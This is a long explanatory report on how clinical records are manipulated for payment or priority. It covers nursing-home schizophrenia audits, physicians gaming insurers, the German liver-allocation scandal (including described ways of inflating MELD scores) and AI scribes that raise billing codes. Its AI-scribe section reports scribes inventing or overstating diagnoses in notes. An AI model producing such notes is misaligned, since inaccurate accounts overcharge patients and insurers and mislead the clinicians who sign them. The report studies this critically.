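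After the pilot, CMS began routine audits of schizophrenia coding, which it announced in *Updates to the Nursing Home Care Compare Website* (2023). CMS uses homes' assessment data to select those that may be diagnosing residents inappropriately. Higher-than-expected rates and diagnoses made after admission can lead CMS to select a home, according to the trade publication McKnight's. A selected home can admit errors and explain how it will correct them, or it can go through the audit, in which a contractor, Myers & Stauffer, reviews its records without visiting.

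The home needs evidence that the resident had symptoms of schizophrenia and that a clinician properly evaluated them. CMS advises homes to rule out dementia and other causes, ask the family about the resident's history and seek records from earlier psychiatric care. A consultant told McKnight's that homes most often failed because they had not documented six months of symptoms, such as delusions, before a new diagnosis.

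This test is stricter than checking the chart for a doctor's statement, which was enough to support many of Kaiser's disputed codes. The test still depends largely on what the home has written. A home might fail because it has lost the old records of a resident who really has schizophrenia, and another might pass because it described dementia symptoms as psychosis for six months.

If a nursing home fails an audit of its schizophrenia coding, CMS gives it one star for quality measures overall and for long-stay measures for six months, according to Washington DSHS's *Updates to the Nursing Home Care Compare Website* (2023). This also lowers the home's overall rating by one star. CMS withholds its short-stay measures rating for six months and its long-stay antipsychotic figure for a year.

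CMS has not published the share of nursing homes that fail its audits of schizophrenia diagnoses. McKnight's reported that by August 2024 the audit programme, which covered thousands of homes, had been running for a year and a half, and some homes had complained to CMS that it had not restored their star ratings on time. The HHS Office of Inspector General urged CMS in March 2026 to publish the audit results and still lists that recommendation as open.

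CMS has also changed the measure. From January 2026, it checks the diagnoses that homes use to exclude residents against claims and Medicare Advantage records, and uses the same sources to find antipsychotics that homes did not report. A home can no longer exclude a resident just by ticking a box on the assessment, though a false diagnosis that a doctor has billed for could still have the same effect.

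### A caution from hospital readmissions

The new calculation could raise a home's published rate in 2026 even if its staff changed nothing. The reverse happened with hospital readmissions, where part of an apparent improvement came from the longer claim form that Medicare introduced in 2011.

If 20 of a hospital's 100 patients are readmitted and the expected number, which Medicare calculates from their recorded diagnoses, is also 20, the hospital is average. If extra codes raise the expected number to 22, the hospital looks about 9% better even though the same 20 patients returned. Ody and colleagues calculated readmission rates twice, once with every code and once with only the first nine on each claim. The results were almost identical until December 2010, then diverged as hospitals adopted a claim form with room for more codes. After Congress created the readmissions penalty, the rate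 fell faster than before, by an extra 1.04 percentage points a year with every code and 0.54 points with nine.

Deliberate exaggeration probably does not explain the gap, partly because the formula relied mostly on diagnoses from the year before the admission. It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the remaining improvement, because after Ody and colleagues adjusted for different starting rates, readmissions had fallen about as much at hospitals and for conditions that the penalty did not cover.

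## Physicians' entries in approval systems and organ waiting lists

Insurers, hospitals and nursing homes change records to earn more or to look better. Doctors also change entries to get one patient something restricted or scarce, such as an antibiotic, a scan or a donor liver.

### An outbreak that began with an approval rule

In May 1998 the University of Virginia Hospital began a programme to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use, which required doctors to document an infection as the reason for prescribing the drugs. That month, the staff who tracked hospital-acquired infections began to count many more of them.

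*A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections* (Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, 2003) compared the sixteen months before the programme with the eight months after it began. Calfee gave the main figures in an interview for *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak* (Hospital Infection Control, 2000).

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections per month | 146 | 171 | +17% |
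| Recorded infections per 1,000 patient-days | 11 | 14.3 | +30% |

About half of the rise in the rate came from a fall in patient-days, the rate's denominator, rather than from documentation. The hospital was admitting fewer patients and sending them home sooner. If patient-days had not fallen, 171 infections a month would have given a rate of about 12.9.

The researchers found no single germ or contaminated source to explain the 25 extra infections a month. Infections for which the laboratory had identified no germ roughly doubled. The increase was mainly in the adult medical and surgical wards where the programme operated, and it began months before antibiotic use changed much. More of the counted infections were also based on the treating doctor's diagnosis instead of specific clinical criteria.

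Calfee thought that doctors had always given antibiotics to some borderline patients, such as those with a fever and few other signs, without writing "pneumonia" in the chart. Now they had to name an infection to continue the same treatment. The approval rule explains the rise much better than shorter stays do. Shorter stays may have left the hospital with sicker patients on average, but that would not explain why the rise began in those wards in that month.

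It is harder to decide whether the new entries were false, because the study did not establish how many patients were infected. Calfee called the borderline patients "gray zone" cases. Recording pneumonia for one of them was misreporting only if the patient didn't have it; otherwise the record was more complete. The hospital kept both the rule and its way of counting infections because the programme was saving money and reducing the pressure that breeds resistant bacteria.

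### What doctors said about insurers' rules

American insurers often refuse to pay for care unless the patient's record meets their conditions. Wynia (2000), in *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients*, asked doctors how often they got around such rules to help a patient. His team mailed the survey to a random sample of 1,124 practising physicians in 1998, and 720 (64%) replied, according to Halyard (2000), in *Study finds that US doctors must deceive insurers*.

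Of the physicians who replied, 39% said they had sometimes used at least one of three tactics. Relias Media's *Study* reports that 28% had exaggerated how ill a patient was to prevent an early discharge, 24% had changed a billing diagnosis, and 10% had recorded signs or symptoms that the patient did not have.

A changed billing diagnosis can be true, unlike an invented symptom. One doctor quoted in Medical Economics' *Managed care* described spending 45 minutes trying to get a CT scan approved, until a clerk said that "headache" would work. If the patient had a headache, the entry was accurate, even though the doctor chose it to get the insurer's approval.

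California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS* reports that 37% of the doctors said patients had at least sometimes asked them to deceive an insurer, and that 29% thought gaming the system was necessary for high-quality care. Doctors in either group were more likely to use the tactics. So were those who felt rushed during visits and those with more than a quarter of their patients on Medicaid, according to Relias Media's *Reports From The Field*. In a passage quoted by the American Academy of Family Physicians, Wynia and his colleagues suggested that these doctors might see manipulation as a "covert" form of patient advocacy. Wynia later told American Medical News (2005) that the public was "unperturbed" by the findings, and that many people were glad to have a doctor on their side.

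The 39% is a share of doctors, so it does not show how many records were wrong. A doctor who exaggerated a few times a year counted the same as one who did it every week. Some may have hidden what they did, and those who did not respond may have behaved differently. A later Medical Economics survey found that 32% of internists and 10% of paediatricians admitted misleading insurers. Wynia suggested that internists face more restrictive rules because they treat many Medicare patients. His own survey is almost thirty years old, so it is better evidence of why doctors do this than of how often they do it today.

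### Numbers typed into imaging software

False entries are easier to measure when a laboratory has also recorded the number that a doctor enters into the software. In *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, Gupta and Raja (2014) compared the two numbers in an emergency department where doctors ordered CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

AuntMinnie's *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software* explains how the software handled an order for a scan. The doctor entered the findings needed for the Wells score, which estimates how likely a clot is. If the score was high, the order went through. If it was low, the doctor also had to enter the result of a D-dimer, a blood test whose result is usually raised when there is a clot. A raised D-dimer let the order proceed, while a normal one brought up a recommendation not to scan.

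The researchers compared the D-dimer results that doctors typed with the laboratory's results for all 1,296 orders in 2011. Doctors entered the result accurately in 1,175 orders (90.7%). In 55 (4.2%), the wrong entry spared the doctor an alert. Some of these were probably typing mistakes, since another 66 orders had wrong entries that didn't spare the doctor an alert. Even if all 55 were deliberate, doctors rarely falsified the D-dimer result.

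However, a doctor determined to get the scan could more easily raise the Wells score. A high score made the D-dimer irrelevant, and one of the items that adds most to it is the doctor's own opinion that a clot is the most likely diagnosis. That opinion can't be checked against a laboratory result, so the study is reassuring about the blood test but provides little evidence about the score.

Mass General Brigham introduced a similar tool at nine hospitals in June 2022. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism* reports that the tool let a CT order proceed if the patient had a positive D-dimer in the previous two days. If software takes such a result directly from the laboratory, the doctor cannot enter it incorrectly.

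### How MELD ranks patients for a liver

If a doctor gets an extra scan approved, the insurer can usually still pay for the next patient's scan. But donor livers are scarce, so moving one patient up the waiting list moves someone else down.

Many countries have ranked liver patients by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. The original version uses three blood tests. Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. With bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and "ln" meaning the natural logarithm, the formula is:

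MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Any test value below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4. The score is rounded and capped at 40. Patients with higher scores receive offers first, except in a few emergencies and special cases. BGH's *Versuchter Totschlag und/oder versuchte Körperverletzung* (2017), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, puts the chance of dying within three months at 1% for a score of 6 and 98% for a score of 40.

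Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed could have a low reading just after treatment. To prevent this from lowering the score, the formula sets creatinine to 4 for anyone who has had dialysis twice in the week before the test. The table shows how this rule affects the score of a patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.

| Part of the score | No dialysis recorded | Dialysis recorded |
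|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| INR | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Creatinine | 0 | 13.27 |
| Constant | 6.43 | 6.43 |
| MELD score | 15 | 28 |

Recording dialysis adds 13 points to the patient's score, although the patient's liver is no worse. A laboratory supplies the three blood values, but the hospital seeking the transplant reports the dialysis, so someone could report it falsely without changing any test results.

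### The German liver scandal

In Germany, hospitals report these values to Eurotransplant, a foundation in the Netherlands that allocates organs for eight countries. *A revealing scandal* (Rehsmann, 2023) describes how an anonymous caller alerted the country's organ donation organisation to illicit practices at Göttingen's university hospital. The case became public in 2012.

Investigators found a clue in patients' blood urea levels. Urea, like creatinine, builds up when the kidneys fail, but it isn't part of the MELD score, so nobody had a reason to alter it. New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted* reports that urea was normal in many patients with supposed kidney problems. Dialysis also removes urea, so one normal result would prove little, but normal results in a large group of these patients are much more suspicious.

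The German Medical Association's audit commission then compared the reports from all 24 liver programmes with the patients' original records. *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Otto, 2013) presents the results.

| Transplant centre | Patients audited | Patients with rule violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 105 | 79 | 75% |
| Münster | 67 | 26 | 39% |
| Leipzig | 265 | 76 | 29% |
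| Munich, Technical University | 135 | 38 | 28% |
| The other 20 centres combined | 610 | 77 | 13% |

DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* reports that auditors found signs of "systematic and deliberate misstatements" at the four named centres. The Leipzig clinic itself said that 38 people had been wrongly registered as dialysis patients between 2010 and 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *Transplant scandal prompts German reforms* (2013). Some violations did not involve false entries, such as listing patients with alcohol-related liver disease who had not completed the six months of abstinence that the rules then required.

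Otto also listed ways to manipulate the blood tests themselves, such as adding urine to the sample or using another patient's blood. Another was to give the patient a drug that slows clotting. The laboratory would then report the patient's true INR, but the formula would wrongly treat the drug's effect as a sign of liver failure. An auditor who compared the reported INR with the laboratory's would find that they matched.

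*Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Verrel, 2020) summarises the first full round of audits, which covered 61 liver, heart and lung programmes and 2,153 transplants from 2010 to 2012. The commission found systematic violations in 23% of the programmes and almost 19% of the transplants. Some lung centres made patients look sicker by testing blood from a vein, which carries less oxygen than blood from an artery. At others, auditors found signs that someone had blacked out or changed parts of the original records.

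Verrel had served on the commission, so he was partly defending his own work. He acknowledged that its teams had not always applied the same standards. This inconsistency makes the percentages less exact, but it would not explain altered documents.

Doctors probably had motives besides helping patients, though a false dialysis entry doesn't show which motive was behind it. The director of a clinic involved in the scandal told Rehsmann that its board had pushed for more transplants, and that the number had risen from 47 to 85 a year. He said that surgeons gained standing from high numbers and that "vanity played a big part".

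### The acquittal and the audits since

Prosecutors charged the former head of transplant surgery at Göttingen with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter and three of bodily harm resulting in death. They sought an eight-year sentence and a ban on practising medicine, according to DW's *Organ transplant doctor acquitted* (2015). The trial court acquitted him in May 2015, and the Federal Court upheld the acquittal in June 2017.

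The main obstacle to convicting the surgeon of attempted manslaughter was intent. The trial court found that he had arranged false dialysis reports for six of the patients at issue in the appeal. It also found that those patients urgently needed a liver, that he operated properly, and that there was no sign of improper payments. To convict him, the court would have had to find that he accepted the possible death of a patient who lost their place. He said he had trusted that the first patient passed over would get another offer in time, because livers were plentiful for people with high scores. The court believed him and held that he could not have foreseen what would happen to patients further down the list.

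For two other patients, the appeal concerned only the alcohol rule. The Federal Court held that breaking this rule could not make the physician guilty, because German law requires parliament to define crimes and the medical association had written the rule.

In 2013, Parliament made it a specific offence for a doctor to deliberately record or report a false state of health to favour a patient on the waiting list, punishable by up to two years in prison. The law could not apply to the Göttingen entries, which were older. Verrel found the acquittal unconvincing and complained that the manipulations the auditors uncovered had led to hardly any criminal penalties.

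The audits may have done more. Staff at every programme now expect one every three years, and a committee rather than a single doctor decides who joins the list. Verrel reports that violations fell sharply in the next two rounds. In its latest report, the Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025*, the commission found no systematic manipulation in 58 programmes after checking the records of 914 recipients. Most of these patients had their transplants between 2019 and 2021.

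The report's tables show no violations anywhere, but they count only cases serious enough for the commission to notify prosecutors. Only half of the 16 heart programmes had mostly followed the rules when registering patients. At one programme, the auditors feared that repeated departures from the rules had given its patients an advantage over those at other centres.

### Changing the treatment instead of the record

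Doctors can also raise a patient's priority without writing anything false. In October 2018, the United States began ranking adults waiting for a heart transplant in six levels of urgency instead of three. The second-highest level included patients on an intra-aortic balloon pump, a balloon in the main artery that inflates between heartbeats to help a failing heart. Most patients who relied on intravenous heart drugs ranked lower, as did stable patients with a long-lasting implanted pump.

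The share of heart recipients who had a balloon pump at the time of the transplant rose quickly, from less than a tenth before the new ranking to more than a quarter after it. American heart patients cannot have become that much sicker within months, so the new ranking is the likely cause.

These records were accurate. An auditor who visited the ward would see the balloon pump in place, so the checks that exposed the German dialysis entries would reveal no error. The change in treatment may also have been medically appropriate for some patients, since a temporary device makes more sense when a heart is likely to arrive within weeks, and it can spare the patient major surgery to implant a permanent pump. But it can cause bleeding, infection and stroke, and a patient who receives one mainly for the priority takes on those risks to move ahead of others on the waiting list. As more patients qualify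 this way, the priority level also becomes a less reliable guide to whose need is most urgent.

A case from the German audits falls between a change in treatment and a false report. Patients on continuous heart drugs could get "high urgency" status, which their hospital had to renew regularly. Verrel describes a centre that gave the drugs only intermittently and did not disclose this. The centre argued that continuous treatment was out of date, but its doses followed the renewal deadlines exactly, which is hard to explain medically.

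Liver specialists told Rehsmann about treatment choices that can affect a patient's score without breaking any rule. A tumour must be within a certain size range to earn a patient extra points, so doctors may treat it with that range in mind. They may also hold off treating failing kidneys, because kidney failure raises the score. The blood tests are genuine, but the patient stays sicker for longer in the hope of getting a liver sooner. Rehsmann calls these choices "tinkering" and regards them as a normal part of transplant care.

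### Whether a doctor may bend a rule for a patient

The usual defence of changing an entry starts from the doctor's duty to the patient. An insurer's rule exists partly to save money, and the doctor knows things about the patient that the form leaves out. If a patient would be denied necessary care because of an honest entry, the doctor may feel that an accurate record matters less than that duty. A court officer who gives a defendant the benefit of the doubt may reason similarly.

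The defence is stronger when the rule itself is bad. Germany's alcohol rule excluded patients even if they were likely to die before completing six months of abstinence. The Federal Court criticised the rule's content as well as its legal basis, and the medical association later allowed exceptions. MELD has flaws too. Muscle produces creatinine, so a patient with little muscle can score too low, and laboratories can differ in their measurements. The court noted that Eurotransplant must follow the scores even when a lower-ranked patient certainly needs the liver more urgently.

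Some transplant doctors also objected that livers go to people too ill to benefit under MELD. Otto called this an "excuse" but showed figures that give it some support. In the Eurotransplant region, 57% of recipients with scores of 35 or more survived for a year, compared with 79% of those with scores below 20.

But a flawed ranking does not justify a false entry for one patient. A surgeon who thinks a patient's score is too low has not examined the people higher on the list, whose scores may also be too low. Their doctors owe them the same duty. If all those doctors falsely reported dialysis, the list would return to roughly its old order, except that patients with real kidney failure would lose the priority they were meant to have. If only some did, the patients of honest doctors would move down the list.

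Patients displaced on an organ waiting list cannot object, because they never learn that someone has overtaken them. A changed record in an insurance case may slightly raise other members' premiums, but on an organ list someone may die waiting, and it is usually impossible to show who.

The Göttingen surgeon's argument that livers were plentiful at the top of the list has some basis. From October 2008 to October 2011, almost 35% of the livers allocated in Germany went through a faster procedure, which Eurotransplant used after centres had refused them, on average more than seven times. But centres refuse livers for several reasons, including poor quality, so some of these would not have suited the patients he bypassed. Even if the first of those patients soon received another liver, the next person could no longer have it, and the delay would pass down the list until it reached someone who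 could not soon get another.

Instead of altering a record, a doctor can ask for an exception or campaign to change the rule, as critics of the alcohol requirement for liver transplants did. The best argument for bending a rule is that both options take time a dying patient may not have. That argument is much more persuasive when the burden is another scan that an insurer can afford than when another patient needs the same liver.

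## AI scribes and higher billing codes

Doctors who wanted to exaggerate a symptom for an insurer once had to write it down themselves. Many now use AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the note. Some scribes also suggest the codes that set the price of the visit. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) by GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress.

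Health systems first bought AI scribes to spare doctors paperwork. Doctors who have an AI scribe also bill slightly more, and insurers and hospitals disagree about whether the higher bills are correct.

### From the conversation to the claim

ASPE's *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), a background paper from the US health department, describes how AI scribes turn speech into a note and billing codes. Almost every step can lead to a higher billing code.

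| Step | What happens | What can raise the code |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A device records the conversation | The doctor says more aloud so that the software captures it |
| Transcript | Speech recognition turns the audio into text | A misheard word adds a condition |
| Draft note | A language model arranges the text into a structured note | A template presents every condition mentioned as one the doctor managed |
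| Suggested codes | Software proposes codes, sometimes after searching older records | Prompts point out unrecorded diagnoses, or a setting favours the higher of two defensible codes |
| Signature | The doctor reviews, edits and signs | The doctor accepts the suggestions without checking them |
| Claim | A coder or a second program sends the final codes to the insurer | Coding software finds extra diagnoses in laboratory results |

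American doctors bill most office visits at a level from 1 to 5. Since 2021 the level has depended on how complex the doctor's decisions were, or on the total time spent. Suppose a doctor renews a prescription for a patient whose high blood pressure is under control. A note that covers only this supports level 3. If the patient also mentions that her diabetes is fine, and the AI scribe writes "type 2 diabetes, stable, continue metformin", the note describes two chronic conditions and supports level 4.

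The note is a more complete record if the doctor asked about the patient's blood sugar and decided not to change the treatment. If the doctor only nodded, the note misreports the visit, even though the patient has diabetes. Many of Kaiser's disputed addenda had the same problem.

Vendors increasingly sell scribes as a way to earn more. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a 2025 funding announcement in which the vendor Ambience Healthcare said its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". Doximity gives doctors a basic scribe for free, so its competitors need to offer more than transcription. Some clinicians also value scribes' help with billing. In the online discussions analysed in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, they said that scribes did not help them see more patients but did capture the wording that payment rules require.

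Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash argued in JAMA Health Forum in January 2026 that using scribes for billing could have unintended consequences. Neprash explains the argument in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, published by the foundation that funded the work. Scribes could save money if they keep exhausted doctors from quitting. But she thinks they may raise spending, because so many now include billing tools. A scribe costs $300 to $500 per user each month, and organisations may press doctors to see more patients to recover the cost. A scribe might also turn a preventive visit, which insurance often covers in full, into a visit about a medical problem, and the patient might learn of the change only from the bill. These are predictions, and Neprash called for better evidence on what happens to spending.

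### Billing before and after doctors got a scribe

The best evidence on individual doctors comes from UCSF Health in San Francisco. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million outpatient visits there between January 2023 and April 2025. They knew which physicians had access to a scribe and from what date, though each physician chose when to use it. They measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare assigns to each service and multiplies by a fixed price. They compared the change in billing among the 698 physicians who got a scribe with the change among the 867 who did not, adjusting for visit length, the patient's other illnesses and several other factors.

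Physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's 2025 prices. They had 0.80 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit. Insurers denied the same proportion of their claims. UCSF reports increases of 5.8% in units and 2.8% in visits, which implies that roughly half of the extra billing comes from extra visits and the rest from billing more per visit. The difference between adjacent visit levels is much larger than 0.04 units, so most visits probably kept the same code while a few moved to a higher one.

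*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) extended the comparison to five academic health systems. UCSF was one of the five, so the two studies are not independent.

| | Holmgren and colleagues | Rotenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with a scribe | 698 | 1,809 |
| Clinicians without one | 867 | 6,772 |
| Extra visits per week | 0.80 | 0.49 |
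| Extra revenue per clinician per month | $254 | $167 |

The second revenue figure covers only office visits and similar consultations, priced at Medicare's rate for each level. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that the gain could reflect extra visits or a shift towards levels 4 and 5. The extra visits alone could explain the whole gain. An additional 0.49 visits a week is about two a month, so $167 a month is about $79 per extra visit, less than Medicare pays for a typical office visit.

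In both studies, most clinicians with a scribe had volunteered for one. Doctors who were already planning to see more patients may have been keener to sign up, although billing at UCSF had followed similar trends in the two groups before adoption. Random assignment would avoid this problem. Rotenstein and colleagues cite two randomised trials of scribes, each at a single site, but only for their results on the time doctors spent on records.

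Individual health systems have reported much larger gains. Dai and colleagues cite Riverside Health in Virginia, which had 11% more units of physician work and 14% more payment-category diagnoses per visit, according to a report published by the vendor Abridge. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) mentions a health system that earned $1,004 more per provider each month, six times the average in the five-system study. Vendors tend to publicise their most successful customers, so these results are probably not typical.

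### The Trilliant analysis of six health systems

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* used insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels, 4 and 5, rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by about 13 to 20 points for new patients. At one system, 80% of new patients' visits were billed at these levels by 2024.

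Trilliant thinks the most likely explanation for the higher billing codes is that doctors used to bill too little, partly because they feared fraud charges. The company sells market data, and its main customers are hospitals, as its research chief Allison Oakes says in Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*. It also works with insurers.

The study gives both sides only weak evidence about scribes. The researchers inferred scribe use from the announcements and did not know which visits involved one. They had no comparison group of systems without scribes. The period began years before most doctors had access to the software, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed partway through. Coding levels were also rising elsewhere. Trilliant's earlier research found that level 4 visits by established patients in physicians' offices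 grew from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

Trilliant also argues that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among software companies or among doctors at unrelated health systems. That may be true of deliberate fraud, but error could also raise codes at several health systems if they bought software with the same flaw. Oakes said there was no "hard evidence" yet for either explanation.

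### Anaemia after childbirth

Insurers have made the most detailed case against AI-assisted coding. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital claims for Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. They looked for diagnoses that had become more common without a matching rise in treatment.

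One was anaemia from heavy bleeding, which can move a birth into a higher-paying billing group. The researchers compared how often hospitals recorded the anaemia with how often they gave mothers a blood transfusion.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where the diagnosis grew by more than 30%: anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| The same hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
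| Other hospitals: anaemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals with fast growth started at about half the rate of the others, so some of the rise could be fuller recording that brought them level. That does not explain why their rate then kept rising to 12.3%. The transfusion figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because doctors usually treat milder anaemia with iron. A hospital that began to record mild cases would report more anaemia but hardly any more transfusions, even if every diagnosis was right.

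A chart audit provides better evidence. One Blue Cross insurer examined maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. The insurer and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the condition. This points strongly to misreporting there. But the insurer had a financial interest in the result, and it chose one of the most extreme examples in the country. The published summary does not give the number of charts or the criteria.

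The researchers inferred the use of AI from surveys, press releases and the timing of the increase, so their analysis does not show that AI produced the codes. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, Luke Chalker of Blue Health Intelligence says that the differences between hospitals were too large and sudden for changes in patients' health to explain. That is a reasonable argument that coding changed, but a hospital could get the same result by having staff send doctors queries about anaemia, as Kaiser allegedly did for other diagnoses.

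The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* (March 2026) links about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide, including at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding. In September, the association estimated that such coding cost its own member companies $942 million from 2023 to 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70% of that amount came from secondary diagnoses. The association noted that software can find many of these diagnoses from a single laboratory value. If so, much of the money may come from programs that search the chart after treatment, and little from scribes.

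The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes of rising coding intensity, including an ageing population. Ageing may explain part of the national trend, but it is a poor explanation for anaemia in women giving birth. Companies that sell the software say it corrects years of incomplete notes (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

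### Coding the recording and the note separately

Because AI scribes start from a recording of the visit, researchers can test these explanations. Experts could code a sample of visits from the recordings, without seeing the note or the bill, while other experts code the same visits from the notes. The table shows the levels each group would find for a typical visit whose code had risen from 3 to 4.

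| Explanation | Without a scribe: recording, note | With a scribe: recording, note |
|---|---|---|
| Old notes left work out | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |
| New notes overstate the visit | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Doctors now do more in each visit | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The comparison needs recordings of visits for which doctors still write their own notes. Without them, auditors could detect overstated notes but could not tell whether notes had become more complete or doctors had changed what they do. Recordings miss what the doctor sees or feels during an examination, and a doctor who knows a scribe is listening may describe more of the work aloud. A recording also cannot establish whether the patient needed any extra work.

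Dai and colleagues recommend that health systems compare the audio of randomly chosen visits with the signed notes. Trilliant says insurers could check disputed claims this way because scribes create a digital record of every visit. But GAO warns that some tools may not keep the recordings or transcripts. A health system that deletes them loses an independent record of the visit.

A randomised trial could isolate the effect of the billing features. Half the doctors would get a scribe that only drafts notes, and the other half would get the same scribe with code suggestions switched on. Any difference in their codes would come from the suggestions, though researchers would still need the recordings to learn which group's codes were right.

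### Invented and omitted content

AI scribes can leave out important information or add things that nobody said. ASPE's paper cites a systematic review that found that error rates in automated notes varied widely. Accuracy tended to be lower when the conversation was long, had several speakers or concerned a complicated case. Doctors have also reported notes with the wrong gender for the patient, inappropriate diagnoses and mistakes about important parts of the visit.

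These errors may lower the billing code by omitting a condition or raise it by inventing one. Small changes in wording can also affect the bill. For an office visit, the coding guidelines do not let a coder report a disease that the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected". If the draft drops that word and the doctor signs it, the coder can report the disease as if it were confirmed.

An overall accuracy rate does not show whether the wrong codes are too high or too low. GAO mentions a developer that says its coding software was more than 95% accurate at a five-hospital system. If 5% of codes are wrong, insurers overpay when all the errors are too high, but the errors may roughly cancel out when they are evenly split. GAO found few independent studies of accuracy and concluded that the effect on health spending is uncertain.

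The main safeguard is the doctor's review before signing. Some studies found that reviewing and correcting the drafts took so long that doctors saved no time. Busy doctors therefore have a reason to skim, and they can easily miss a plausible sentence about an examination that never took place. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that such mistakes are hard to detect and could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Dai and colleagues recommend switching off any feature that accepts suggestions automatically, so that the doctor must actively review each diagnosis and billing code.

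### Why unchanged denials do not show accuracy

UCSF said the unchanged denial rate in its study suggested that the notes "met payer standards". Two Stanford researchers went further in an editorial published with the study, writing that scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity", according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

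The denial rate does not support that conclusion, because denials would stay flat whether the new codes were right or wrong. Insurers usually process a claim for an office visit without reading the note, and they often deny claims for reasons unrelated to the code level, such as lapsed coverage or a missing approval. If a clinic billed 100 level 3 visits as level 4, an insurer might pay all of them. If the insurer did ask for the notes, it would see text that supports the higher level, since the scribe produced the text before anyone chose the code.

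An insurer can also pay a claim at a lower level, which is not necessarily a denial. Holmgren and colleagues' data ended in April 2025, six months before one large insurer began doing this automatically. The researchers were more careful than the editorial and called for research into whether the extra units reflected more care, accurate coding or upcoding.

### Automatic downcoding

In October 2025, Cigna began lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level, according to Dai and colleagues. Aetna Better Health has introduced similar reviews. Lowering claims this way, known as downcoding, lets an insurer cut payments without proving that any particular note is wrong.

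Neprash notes that such measures can be unpopular with clinicians. One likely reason is that they can also reduce payment for correct claims. Suppose an insurer pays $100 for level 3 and $130 for level 4, and a doctor submits 100 level 4 claims, of which 80 are correct and 20 should be level 3. The correct payment is $12,400. If the insurer pays the claims as billed, it overpays by $600. If it lowers them all to level 3, it underpays by $2,400, unless the doctor appeals. An appeal over $30 may cost more in staff time than it recovers. The American Hospital Association similarly complains that when insurers reduce payments because they suspect upcoding, providers must go through burdensome appeals "simply to be paid" for necessary care.

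Insurers reply that someone has to pay for the higher codes. The consultancy PwC expects medical costs in employer health plans to rise by 9% in 2027 and lists AI documentation tools among the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). Axios also reports that insurers and providers in a working group run by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a research organisation, agreed that coding intensity had risen. The providers' agreement is good evidence of a rise because they have little to gain from acknowledging it, but it does not show how much of the rise was justified.

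Downcoding may also encourage more doctors to buy scribes, because a longer note makes a level 4 claim easier to defend. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to respond to rising codes by lowering their basic rates for everyone. A small practice that still writes its own notes would then earn less for the same visits, even if its codes had always been accurate. Dai and colleagues suggest that regulators require insurers to publish their downcoding criteria and let doctors appeal. They also suggest that audits focus on unjustified codes without penalising complete notes.

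## Pretrial officers and risk scores

A wrong entry in a pretrial report can help keep someone in jail who has not been convicted, whereas a wrong billing code costs an insurer or a patient money.

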